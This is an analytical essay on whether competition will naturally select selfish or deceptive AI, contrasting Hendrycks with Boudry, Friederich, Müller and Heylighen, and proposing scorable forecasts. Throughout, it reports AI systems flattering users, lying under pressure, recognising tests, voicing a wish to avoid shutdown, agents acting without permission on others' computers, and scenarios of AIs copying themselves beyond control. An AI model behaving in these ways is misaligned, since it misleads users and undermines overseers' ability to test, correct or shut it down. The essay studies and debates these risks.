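The comparison with aviation is weaker than they suggest, because everyone hears about a plane crash, while someone whose assistant lies to them may never find out. Müller and colleagues make the related objection that people can test a complex AI only by watching what it does, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer who tests it in 10,000 conversations has about a one in ten chance of seeing the failure. If customers then have 100 million conversations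 with it, it will fail about 1,000 times. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged animals by what they could see, but a breeder sells a litter of puppies, while an AI developer can release millions of copies of the same model.

Control over copying also doesn't guarantee the traits that people want. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, the experimenters set the payments and decided how to replace bankrupt agents, so the agents counted as domesticated under Boudry and Friederich's test. But charging for words still produced careless agents, because more accurate agents tended to use more words, even in the version without payments. Boudry and Friederich could accept this, since their example of poisonous potatoes is similar.

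### Does selection for deception presuppose selfishness?

The obvious reply from Hendrycks to the domestication argument is that an intelligent AI may work out what people are selecting for and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI which understood its situation would do so, but they object that such deceptive intentions "already seem to presuppose selfishness". This threatens to make the argument circular, because selection is supposed to explain why AIs become selfish in the first place.

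The objection works against the story of a scheming AI, but not against a simpler story in which some models mislead people because of a flaw in training and gain users as a result. These models need no motive, just as the first moth with false markings didn't intend to fool anyone. Boudry accepts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that blind evolution can produce deception without intent.

Boudry and Friederich have a better objection. They argue that the process would count as Darwinian only if deception built up over many generations, each a little more selfish and dominant than the last, and developers failed at every stage to stop it. They say nobody has given a compelling reason to expect that.

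However, the critics explicitly set aside disasters in which a deceptive AI appears without a gradual build-up, because natural selection wouldn't cause them. So the critics could be completely right about selection, and people who worry about deceptive AI for other reasons could also be right.

### The exception for AIs that escape control

Boudry and Friederich concede that AIs could "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision, as animals do when they escape human control and breed on their own. If such AIs also varied and competed for computing power or money, blind selection could make them selfish and resistant to being switched off. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this danger would be grave.

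They add that an AI could escape human control without being subject to blind selection, because an intelligent system might plan its own evolution. That could be just as bad for us, but it wouldn't support Hendrycks's argument.

A commenter on Boudry's essay cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI has collapsed. It hasn't by Boudry and Friederich's test, which depends on who controls reproduction. A dog that slips its lead and bites a neighbour is dangerous but still domesticated. OpenAI's agents acted without permission, but OpenAI could still decide whether to build later models from them.

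### Can "domestication" fail as a claim?

Boudry and Friederich would also call AI weapons "domesticated" if an army kept selecting the systems that were best at killing, because people would control the systems' reproduction. They warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", and write of breeding in general that "everything depends on the desires of the breeders".

This is consistent, but it means calling AI domesticated predicts very little about how it will behave. The table separates four claims that are easy to confuse.

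| Claim | What would have counted against it by the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People control which AIs get copied | A population of AIs that kept copying itself without people | No publicly documented case |
| Developers try to weed out selfish or deceitful AIs | Leading developers knowingly keeping such AIs on sale | Mostly right, but OpenAI brought back GPT-4o despite its known faults |
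| Selfish AIs are at a disadvantage, other things equal | Deceptive AIs gaining users faster than similar honest ones | Nobody has measured it |
| AI is domesticated, whatever traits people select for | Only the loss of human control over copying | No harmful trait could count against it |

The claim about disadvantage is the one that contradicts Hendrycks, but it has no date, and its defenders could use "other things equal" to explain away counterexamples. If a deceptive model sold well, they could say it was also cheaper or more capable. The phrase is reasonable in a causal claim, but a test would have to specify which things must be equal.

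Boudry's later replies rely on the broadest claim. When critics objected that websites may select for AIs that keep people hooked, and criminals for AIs that attack, he answered in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people had bred those AIs for traits they valued. That is true by his definition, but if an honest AI and a manipulative one both count as domesticated, neither can be evidence that domestication makes AIs well behaved. Hendrycks's appendix has the opposite fault, since it counts almost any human choice made under competition as natural selection, so both sides can use the same manipulative chatbot as an example.

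Boudry does offer some evidence about behaviour. He cites the writer Will Rinehart's observation that models have scored better on alignment tests over time, and comments, "This is domestication working as advertised." We can compare this claimed trend with other measures. The MASK honesty scores showed no such common trend. Newer models are also better at recognising tests, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour elsewhere.

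### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

The argument resumed in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution "may soon emerge". They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the same distinction between domestication and going feral.

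"May soon" is hedged and undated, so the forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong. TechRadar's headline for *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* made the forecast sound much more certain by calling Darwinian evolution "inevitable" for autonomous systems. Any score should be based on Müller and colleagues' own wording.

Boudry answered in Quillette on 19 May, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and gave a fuller version in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. They disagreed on several points:

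- **How close today's methods are to an ecosystem.** Müller and colleagues pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the system keeps useful versions. Boudry replied that the agents reproduce mainly by doing well on coding tests that people chose, so this is still breeding.
- **Whether intelligence makes AIs harder to control.** Müller and colleagues argued that breeders select animals for traits such as fur colour, which don't affect how easy they are to control. People select AIs for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry replied that chess programs have far surpassed humans without becoming harder to control.
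- **Whether many breeders still amount to control.** Müller and colleagues objected that anyone can copy and modify an open model, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replied that thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced most crops and breeds in the same way.

Boudry is right about the Darwin Gödel Machine as he describes it. His chess example is much weaker, because a chess program can only make chess moves. He and Friederich note in their article that a chess program has no conception of what it is, and they contrast it with the more self-aware systems they expect companies to build.

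On the number of breeders, Boudry argues that varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs will end up alike. That should be true of traits people disagree about, such as how chatty an assistant is. But a trait that helps an AI with almost every customer, such as seeming more competent than it is, could spread no matter how much customers' preferences vary.

Müller and colleagues also compared AI with bacteria. Antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply, and imperfect attempts to stamp out evolving AIs could similarly favour those that are best at evading control. Boudry agreed, and he even thinks that AIs reproducing in the wild are "bound to happen at some point in the future", through accident or malice. The absence of such AIs in 2026 therefore doesn't favour him over his opponents.

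He expects the result to be an arms race like the one against computer viruses, which have caused decades of trouble but no true catastrophe. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, or predators their prey. In a footnote he admits that humans are an exception, because they have driven several large animals to extinction, but he thinks feral AIs would face well-behaved AIs that could hunt them down. This forecast also has no date and can't be tested until some AIs go feral.

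On 2 July, the journal published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism with a reply. In the reply, Müller and colleagues argued that the stakes justify acting before the evidence is complete, and that people should speculate about timing only with "restrained confidence". They also admitted that the copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Boudry responded that excessive caution also does harm, citing the suspension of AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine over blood clots, when Covid itself caused far more of them. This part of the dispute is about what governments should do, which no forecast could settle.

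### Which side named a test

Boudry came closest to naming a condition that someone could check. He wrote in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that showing deception among AIs to be Darwinian would require "deceptive agents outcompeting honest ones over many generations of selection". Deceptiveness would have to be heritable and help the agents spread in the environment where people use them. If researchers observed all this among AIs that people control, it would count heavily against him, because he also claims that AIs won't evolve selfishness "unless you allow them to go feral".

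He doesn't say how many generations he means by "many". In the same essay he writes that a desire for dominance would take "thousands of generations of blind selection" unless someone programmed it in, and in *What Does AI Want?* he mentions "millions of rounds". How long this would take depends heavily on the number and on what counts as a generation. If each new model from a company is a generation, and it releases five a year, a thousand generations take 200 years. If an agent copies itself every hour, a thousand take six weeks, though a million would still take more than a century.

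Simple behaviour can also change much faster than that. Accuracy in the token market collapsed while Pilgrim and colleagues replaced about two of the 20 agents per round, enough in total to replace the whole population about two and a half times. Boudry therefore can't assume that harmful traits always need thousands of generations to evolve, though this result doesn't refute him, because a habit of skipping arithmetic isn't a drive for dominance.

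In their reply, Müller and colleagues listed worrying abilities that AIs already have, but they didn't say what observation, or how many years without evolving AIs, would make them less worried.

Rana and Singh (2026) argued in a letter to the same journal a week later, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems would be hard to govern without measurable thresholds. They proposed checking an AI system for five properties: whether it can copy itself, whether changes persist in later versions, how it varies, what it is selected for, and what it can reach outside its own software. An auditor could use the list to judge whether a system can evolve, but not to predict whether evolution would make it selfish.

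## Whether events were predicted or explained afterwards

By late 2026, people on both sides could explain why chatbots flattered their users, why thousands protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and why agents broke into other companies' computers. But explaining events after they happen (retrodiction) is much easier than forecasting them. How much credit either side deserves depends on what people already knew in March 2023, and on whether the rival view would have led us to expect the same events.

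### Why a forecast can count for more

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, notes that thinkers from Leibniz to Popper held that evidence supports a theory less if it was already known when the theory was proposed. Philosophers now usually draw the line slightly differently. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, says that a hypothesis "accommodates" data if it was designed to fit them, and "predicts" data if it fits them without being designed to. Astronomers knew about a slow shift in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein published general relativity, but the shift can still count as a prediction of his theory because he seemingly didn't use it to build the theory.

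In the excerpts published as *Science as Successful Prediction*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1970) added that a predicted fact must be improbable, or even impossible, given what people knew before. Someone who has seen one white swan and announces that all swans are white makes no progress by finding another white one. Lakatos also rejected saving a theory by reinterpreting words. By his standard, calling a popular chatbot "domesticated" or "naturally selected" achieves nothing unless the label leads someone to discover an unexpected fact.

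The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment of Maher's that shows why timing seems to matter. Two people give the same list of 100 coin tosses. One has watched the first 99, recites them, and predicts heads for the last. The other writes down all 100 before anyone tosses the coin, and gets the first 99 right. Most of us would trust the second person about the last toss, because they probably have a reliable method. The chance of getting 99 tosses right by guessing is (1/2)⁹⁹.

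Marc Lange, another philosopher, changed the example so that the tosses alternate between tails and heads. The second person's advantage then almost disappears, because anyone who has seen the first 99 tosses can continue the pattern.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, offer another explanation for the advantage of prediction. Data contain errors and accidents, and a theory that fits them too closely, or "overfits", will do badly on new data. They suggest that accommodation, which means fitting a theory to data already known, is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

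Their example has two scientists. Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and forecasts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. A formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike estimates how well each type of theory will forecast:

score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version) − k

Here k is the number of parameters the scientist can adjust. Suppose Penny's theory has two adjustable parameters and a log probability of −20, while Annie's has nine and a log probability of −16. Annie's fits the data better, but subtracting k gives her a score of −25 to Penny's −22, so we should expect Penny's theory to forecast better. Once we have the scores, it no longer matters who saw the data before forming her theory. If we can't calculate them, Penny's successful forecast is a useful clue that she didn't overfit.

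Nobody can calculate such a score for Hendrycks's paper or his critics' essays, because they are verbal arguments. They also leave a lot to adjust, including what counts as selfish, which AIs count as influential and how long selection takes, so it helps to check who said what before the events.

### The case that timing is irrelevant

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason supports the hypothesis, while a lucky guess is no better supported for having come before the data.

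In some cases, fitting a hypothesis to the data is plainly a good method. The philosopher Colin Howson imagined an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. If we draw a ticket 1,000 times, replacing it each time, and get black 300 times, we should conclude that about 30 per cent of the tickets are black. We built that hypothesis entirely from the data, and the data support it very well.

Accommodation can even have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén argues that nobody can have faked data to support a hypothesis that no one had thought of yet. There is no reason to suspect fraud in the research on AI deception, but a milder version of his point applies. Hendrycks co-wrote the MASK benchmark after publishing his argument, so someone with a known view helped choose the situations in which models might lie. This concern doesn't apply to a study of flattery that other researchers finished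 before Hendrycks's paper appeared.

John Worrall's position lies between the two. He distinguishes the core of a theory from the details it leaves open, which he calls free parameters. An observation used to set a free parameter supports the completed theory only if we have separate evidence for the core. The core of Hendrycks's argument is that AI development meets the Lewontin conditions, which leave open which traits will spread. If we see that flattering AIs are popular and conclude that selection favours flattery, we have set a free parameter. The conclusion may be sensible, but the observation doesn't count as a successful test of the core.

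By Keynes's standard, Hendrycks has something in his favour whatever the date, because he argued from animals, ideas and web browsers rather than starting from a list of AI incidents. How much that helps depends on whether AIs are similar enough to those cases.

Even people who think timing is irrelevant can object to passing off a known result as a forecast. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, quotes a comparison of this practice to fabricating experimental results. Hendrycks doesn't do this. He presents Cicero and Xiaoice as existing systems and labels Hinton's later remark as later. But his readers could still mistakenly count later examples of things he already knew about as successful predictions.

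### What was on record by March 2023

Researchers had measured flattery in language models three months before Hendrycks's paper appeared. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them. They also found that training on human feedback made models express a stronger desire to avoid being shut down. Hendrycks later wrote that current training methods "could incentivize sycophantic behavior", a weaker claim than the published evidence supported.

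People had also protested over changes to a chatbot they loved. In February 2023, the company behind Replika, an AI companion, removed its erotic role-play. Many users were distressed, and some said they felt they had lost a partner. The company restored the feature for existing users in late March, days before Hendrycks posted his paper. In 2025, OpenAI similarly withdrew GPT-4o and restored it after users protested.

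Cicero, the Diplomacy-playing AI that Hendrycks cites, dates from 2022. The table compares these precedents with later events that seem to confirm what he wrote.

| Later event | What people already knew | What was still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 | Larger models tended to echo users' views | Whether developers would fix the problem before releasing popular models |
| Protests when OpenAI removed GPT-4o | Replika's users had protested and got a feature back | Whether people would become as attached to a general-purpose assistant |
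| Models lying under pressure in MASK | Cicero had deceived human players | How often general-purpose models would lie |
| Models recognising tests | No reported case in a language model | Whether it would happen at all |

The predictions about flattery, attachment and deception were therefore extrapolations from known facts. Hendrycks still deserves some credit for them, because developers could have trained these problems away and didn't. But anyone who had read the news about Replika could have expected users to protest if a company removed another chatbot they loved, without needing a theory of evolution.

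Test detection is the best candidate for a real prediction, but whether it counts as one depends on which theory it is compared with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Musgrave counted a prediction as novel only if the best competing theory didn't make it too. Researchers who worried about flawed training had described in 2019 how a model might behave well during training and differently once in use. Hendrycks uses their term, "deceptively aligned", in his appendix. So the prediction's success is evidence against the view that AIs would never notice tests, but not against the flawed-training view that Hendrycks was trying to replace.

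His reasons for expecting it also owed little to selection. His main comparison was with Volkswagen's cheating software, which engineers had written deliberately.

### Flattery as evidence for both sides

Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread. His example is a "yes man" that tells users what they want to hear at the expense of their long-term interests. This is selfish in his broad sense of the word, because the assistant gains users but leaves them worse off.

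The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He argues that living things have their own goals because they must constantly maintain themselves or die, and natural selection removed those that failed. A language model doesn't have to maintain itself, and it takes its goals from its users. If the power fails, the model stops and the data centre's staff deal with the problem. People select AI for usefulness, he writes, which makes it "the opposite of selfish, dominant, or competitive". They also select it for being submissive or sycophantic, so he thinks we needn't worry that AIs will want to enslave or exterminate us.

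Heylighen and Hendrycks agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both think that pleasing users helps an AI spread and can harm those users. Heylighen warns that chatbots have encouraged people in delusions, and that some people have developed psychosis or killed themselves. The two disagree about how to describe an AI that flatters, and its flattery can't settle the question. Heylighen calls it submissive because it has no wish to dominate anyone. Hendrycks calls it selfish, but his use of the word doesn't require the AI to have wishes.

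Neither Hendrycks nor Heylighen predicted that AI systems would flatter users. Hendrycks wrote after researchers had measured flattery, and Heylighen wrote more than a year after OpenAI had to withdraw an update because of it. Pedro Domingos had forecast earlier, in a 2015 passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, that systems would multiply if they served us slightly better. But his forecast was about service, and a system that flatters us may serve us badly.

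To separate the two views, we need a case where pleasing someone conflicts with keeping them as a user. Suppose someone asks a companion chatbot to help them spend less time with it. A submissive assistant would help. An assistant that had spread by holding people's attention, like the addictive technologies among Hendrycks's examples, might try to talk them out of it. The evidence would favour Hendrycks if popular assistants discouraged users in this way more often than unpopular ones of similar quality, and Heylighen if popular assistants nearly always helped.

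### How much a shared observation is worth

Bayes' theorem can measure how much an observation favors one view over another, even when it is likely under both. We divide the observation's probability under one view by its probability under the other to get the likelihood ratio. We then multiply our previous odds between the views by this ratio to get our new odds.

Suppose Hendrycks's view gives flattery a probability of 0.9 and Heylighen's gives it 0.85. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.85, or about 1.06. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should move only from 50 per cent to about 51.4 per cent in favour of Hendrycks. Making the odds ten to one would take 41 independent observations of this strength. A hundred reports of flattery from the same chatbot don't help much, because they aren't independent.

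An observation that is unlikely under both views can be far more informative than one that is likely under both. If one view gives an event a probability of 0.3 and the other only 0.03, the ratio is 10, and someone who was 50 per cent confident in the first view should move to 91 per cent if the event happens.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody wrote theirs down in advance. Hendrycks lists real usefulness among the traits that help AIs spread, and also mentions accuracy, so he could have explained blunt, accurate assistants too. So could Heylighen. After an event, people are tempted to say that their theory made it almost certain, but neither writer can assign a probability of 0.9 to both flattery and bluntness, because the two can't add up to more than 1. If Hendrycks's argument left the matter open and gave flattery a probability of only 0.5, the ratio would fall to 0.59, and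 flattery would count slightly in favour of Heylighen.

Publishing a probability before the event doesn't make it more accurate, but it does prevent the author from raising it afterwards. Even Keynes could accept that timing matters for this reason.

Flattery may be more likely under flawed training than under either view, and Hendrycks himself blames "the current paradigm of training" for the problem. Flattery is therefore not much of a reason to prefer his account to the training account.

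### Where the evolutionary and training views differ

The appendix to Hendrycks's paper contains a table of twelve contrasts between his "evolutionary" view and one he calls "Unreliable Training Causes Misalignment". The table is the best place to look for observations that would distinguish the two views, but he wrote both columns. Few people who worry about training would accept, for example, that the only relevant AI is the one in the top laboratory's server room, so an observation that refutes this claim may not be evidence against a view anyone holds.

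Some of the contrasts lead to different expectations, but several aren't predictions. Comparing AI with an optimiser or with a living thing is a choice of metaphor, and preferring many safety measures to a single "airtight solution" is advice. The contrast about intent is hard to test because Hendrycks says AIs can behave selfishly "with or without intent", which includes what the other view expects.

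| Training view, according to Hendrycks | Evolutionary view | What would separate them | Has anyone looked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one AI matters | Many AIs matter | Whether one developer leaves the rest far behind | Yes, and none had by 2026 |
| Aligning an AI to a person is enough | Group effects and malicious people also matter | Whether obedient AIs still cause harm | Partly, since many models in MASK lied on someone's instructions |
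| Any misalignment leads to doom | Some misalignment is inevitable | Whether very powerful but imperfect AIs prove survivable | Not possible yet |
| An AI seeks power | AIs improve their fitness, sometimes by giving up power | Whether agents stop seeking power when it loses them customers | Not in the studies described so far |
| An AI suddenly wipes us out | People gradually become a second-class species | Which happens, if either does | Not possible yet |

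The results on the number of AIs and on obedient AIs support Hendrycks's claims, but ordinary economics and common sense lead to the same expectations. Gradual erosion should leave signs along the way, such as people losing skills. A sudden disaster might come without any, so years without signs are only weak evidence against it.

The contrast about power would be the most useful to test. An AI that seeks power because of a flaw in training should keep seeking it until someone fixes the flaw, even if it loses users as a result. On the evolutionary view, AIs that seek power should become rarer when doing so loses them users. An experimenter could let agents take extra access to customers' files in two markets, one where customers who notice leave and one where they stay. Pilgrim and colleagues couldn't test this in their markets, because their agents had no files to seize.

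Another difference appears in the text around the table, where Hendrycks writes that selfish traits "cannot be readily patched by adjusting an AI's training objective". If he is right and competition continues, misbehaviour should tend to return after developers fix it, whereas a good fix should last if training is the main cause.

The evidence is mixed. The MASK scores fit the training view better, since honesty rose in Anthropic's models and fell in Meta's, though both companies faced much the same competition. But scores for two versions can't show whether an improvement lasts. Pilgrim and colleagues' result fits the evolutionary view better, though it shows carelessness, which isn't the same as deception. Nobody retrained the model behind their agents, so training can't explain why the agents became accurate in one market and careless in the other.

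A larger experiment could vary both training and market selection. Researchers would train some models with a reward that favours convincing falsehoods and others with a reward that penalises them, then place half of each group in a competitive market. In the market, they would fine-tune new versions from the models that won customers; outside it, they would fine-tune new versions from randomly chosen models. If the models penalised for falsehoods became deceptive only in the market, selection would be the better explanation. If those models stayed honest in both settings, and the models rewarded for falsehoods deceived people equally often in both, training would be the better explanation.

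## How to state such arguments so that they can be scored

More precise wording would have made the 2023 claims easier to score, but their subject is part of the difficulty. Hendrycks was warning about structural risk, which is harm that comes from the incentives of many actors rather than a fault in one system. In one of his examples, a fishery, every fisher earns more by catching more and none can save the stock by holding back alone, so they may fish it to collapse even though nobody wants that.

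He also imagines a war in which commanders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they give their AI weapons more autonomy. If they refuse and the enemy doesn't, they are certain to lose. Commanders on both sides may rationally take the risk, even though it could lead to human extinction. Replacing one weapon or one commander wouldn't change the incentive. If he is right about such cases, testing AI models one at a time will miss the danger even if every test is accurate.

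### Why structural risks are hard to score

Structural harm is often slow. Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 3 per cent a year, and the annual survey can be wrong by 20 per cent in either direction. After three years the stock has fallen by about 9 per cent, but the survey might still show growth. People's ability to work without AI could decline just as slowly.

There may also be no single event to forecast. A company comes to depend on AI through hundreds of small decisions, so nobody can name the day it could no longer go back.

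Even when something has clearly changed, people disagree about how to measure it. The earlier comparison used eight reasonable measures of whether competition had eroded safety, and their results conflicted.

Finally, a warning can prevent what it forecasts. If the fishers hear that their stock will collapse, agree on quotas and save it, the warning was useful even though the collapse never came. But someone whose warning was baseless can also claim afterwards that it prevented a collapse.

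### Escape clauses and conditional forecasts

An escape clause is a condition under which an argument's conclusion wouldn't follow. Hendrycks writes that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could thwart natural selection. In his abstract, he proposes several remedies and writes that these, "or others that resolve the problems we pose", will be necessary. The quoted phrase covers any remedy that works.

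Such clauses are reasonable. A doctor who says that a patient will die without treatment isn't wrong if the patient gets treatment and lives. But Hendrycks doesn't say how much coordination would be enough. By 2026, governments had passed some AI laws, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their work. His defenders could say that these steps were enough if AIs turn out to be harmless in 2030, or that they were too weak if AIs turn out to be harmful.

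A conditional forecast removes that choice by defining the condition in advance. For example:

"Event X will happen by 31 December 2028, unless governments have by then enforced a common limit on AI training for at least a year, covering developers who own 80 per cent of the computing power for frontier models."

If governments enforce the limit, the forecast is void and goes unscored. If they don't enforce it and X doesn't happen, the forecaster was wrong. Metaculus, a forecasting website, similarly annuls questions it cannot settle. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) labels each question with the date on which Metaculus resolved or annulled it.

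A claim's condition shouldn't overlap with its outcome. "Competition will erode safety unless developers take safety seriously" can't be proved wrong, because any developer whose safety holds up will be judged to have taken it seriously.

A forecaster should also publish a probability for the condition itself. If C is coordination, the overall probability of X is

P(X) = P(C) × P(X | C) + P(not C) × P(X | not C)

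Suppose a supporter of the selection argument gives coordination a probability of 0.1, and gives X a probability of 0.2 with coordination and 0.7 without it. The overall probability of X is then 0.02 + 0.63, or 0.65. A critic who thinks coordination makes no difference could also say 0.65. They would agree on how likely X is but disagree about whether coordination affects it, so stating the argument requires the conditional probabilities.

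Only one of the conditions will come about, so a single forecast can't test whether coordination helps. Testing that would require comparing several countries or markets, some with binding limits and some without. Someone whose warning succeeded could also earn credit this way, because the harm should be rarer where people acted on the warning.

### Four claims rewritten as forecasts

Other people can make a loose forecast precise if its author doesn't. For example, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's prediction about "powerful AI" so that it can turn out true or false.

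A forecast is easier to grade when it defines its terms. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. It rates this "mostly false" and notes that the unevenness of AI's abilities made the claim difficult to evaluate. Victor Taelin forecast that by the end of 2025 his company would have general AI, which he defined as AI that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as well as he could. The verdict on that forecast was simply "false".

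The table contains rewritten versions of four of the 2023 claims, each with a deadline of 31 December 2028. The wording, thresholds and probabilities are illustrations, not the views of Hendrycks, his critics or anyone else.

| | Safety erosion | Lapse of human checks | Spread of deceptive models | Difficulty of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Models released in 2028 by the five developers that lead Epoch AI's index on 1 January 2027 | Pull requests with visible AI use in the repositories that Bodkin and colleagues studied | The 20 model lines with the most traffic on Vercel on 31 December 2026 | Text models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google schedule for retirement in 2027 and 2028 |
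| Measure | Share that an outside evaluator tested before release | Share with a recorded human review | Rank correlation between dishonesty and growth in usage share | Share whose retirement the developer reverses or delays by at least a month |
| Data source | Developers' system cards | Public repository records | An honesty benchmark and Vercel's traffic figures | Developers' retirement notices |
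| Threshold | At least 10 percentage points below the same developers' 2026 share | Below 60% in the last three months of 2028 | 0.3 or more | At least 10 percentage points above the share for 2025 and 2026 |
| Supporter's probability | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Critic's probability | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Void if | A law requires outside testing | The records cover fewer than 1,000 such pull requests | Vercel doesn't publish the shares | Either period has fewer than 20 retirements |

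All four would also be void if governments enforced the common limit on training described above.

The forecast about safety is void if a law requires outside testing. Developers might then test their models only to comply, so the result would be weak evidence about the effects of unrestrained competition.

The rate of human checks starts at about 72 per cent, so a fall below 60 would be more than normal fluctuation. A second question could test whether people stopped checking because errors were rare, as Hendrycks expects, or because they had too much to review. If the share of AI-written changes that developers later reverse falls by half while reviews decline, errors have probably become rarer. If that share stays the same, overload is the more likely cause.

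The forecast about switching off AI models is stated in terms of delays and reversals because OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o involved both. It covers only ways people might keep a model running. An AI that copied itself to other computers would need a separate question.

The critic's probability shows whether a question is worth asking, because an event that both sides expect supports neither. The question about human checks is the least useful of the four by this test, because a critic who expects reviewers to be overloaded would also expect fewer reviews.

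### One forecast worked through

The forecast about deceptive models needs the most care. It uses model lines, such as all versions of Claude Sonnet, rather than individual versions, because most versions would lose users to their own successors within two years.

Testers would give the current version of each model line an honesty benchmark every six months from January 2027 to July 2028. They would use scenarios that developers hadn't seen, and average the share in which the model lied. A line's growth is its share of traffic on 31 December 2028 divided by its share two years earlier. If a developer withdraws a line, the line stays in the sample with a final share of zero.

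The researchers would then rank the lines by dishonesty and by growth. Here is an invented example with only five:

| Line | Scenarios in which it lied | Usage share, start to end | Growth | Dishonesty rank | Growth rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% to 15% | 1.50 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 10% to 20% | 2.00 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 40% | 20% to 16% | 0.80 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
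| D | 30% | 30% to 27% | 0.90 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 10% | 30% to 22% | 0.73 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where d is the difference between a line's two ranks and n is the number of lines. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value of 1 would mean that the more a line lied, the faster it grew. A value of −1 would mean the opposite, and 0 would mean no consistent pattern.

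More capable models might both lie more and attract more users. The researchers should therefore use each model line's price and ability to estimate its growth and dishonesty, subtract those estimates from the observed values, and rank the lines on each of the two differences.

With 20 lines and no real connection, the measured correlation would still reach 0.3 by chance roughly one time in ten. If the real correlation were 0.5, the measured one would fall below 0.3 about one time in five. Lowering the threshold would miss fewer real effects but produce more false alarms.

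The sample is also biased, because Vercel's customers are software developers, who can often check whether an AI's code works. Dishonest models might do better among people who ask for medical or personal advice, so a low correlation on Vercel wouldn't rule out selection for deception elsewhere.

### The Brier score

Suppose the correlation turns out to be 0.41, so the event has occurred. The Brier score measures how far each forecaster was from the truth:

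(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Probability given | Score if the event occurs | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The supporter, who said 0.7, scores 0.09, and the critic, who said 0.2, scores 0.64. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful benchmark for an uninformed forecast.

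Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 0.7 and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, where lower is better. If they say 0.9 instead, they can expect 0.25. This matters for people who write warnings, since they may be tempted to sound more certain than they are.

The result of one question is limited evidence about who is right. If the critic is right and the true chance is 0.2, the event will still happen one time in five, and the supporter will then score much better. If the supporter is right and the true chance is 0.7, the critic will score better three times in ten. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio favours the supporter by 3.5 to 1, which should raise someone's confidence in the supporter's view from 50 per cent to about 78 per cent.

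Ten independent questions with the same probabilities would be far more informative. The forecaster with the wrong probability would then come out ahead only about 3 to 5 per cent of the time. But questions about the same industry aren't independent, because one cause, such as a popular new training method, can decide several of them at once. If the outcomes have an average correlation r, then n questions are worth about

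n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, ten questions are worth fewer than three, and even a thousand are worth only about 3.3. At 0.05, it takes 19 questions to do the work of ten. Supporters and critics should therefore aim for about twenty questions that overlap as little as possible, by using different traits, countries, kinds of customer and sources of data.

Asking about several thresholds on one measure adds less evidence, but it shows how large an effect the forecaster expects. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes its forecasts in pairs. The writer gave AIs about an 80 per cent chance of managing the easier task in each pair that year and about a 20 per cent chance of managing the harder one. A supporter of Hendrycks could similarly give a probability of 0.8 to a correlation above 0.2 and a probability of 0.2 to a correlation above 0.6.

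### How the forecasts in AI 2027 were graded

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, uses specific figures to describe how a fictional company's AIs take over AI research and become superintelligent. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains the choice to be specific. He says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when any particular one is unlikely.

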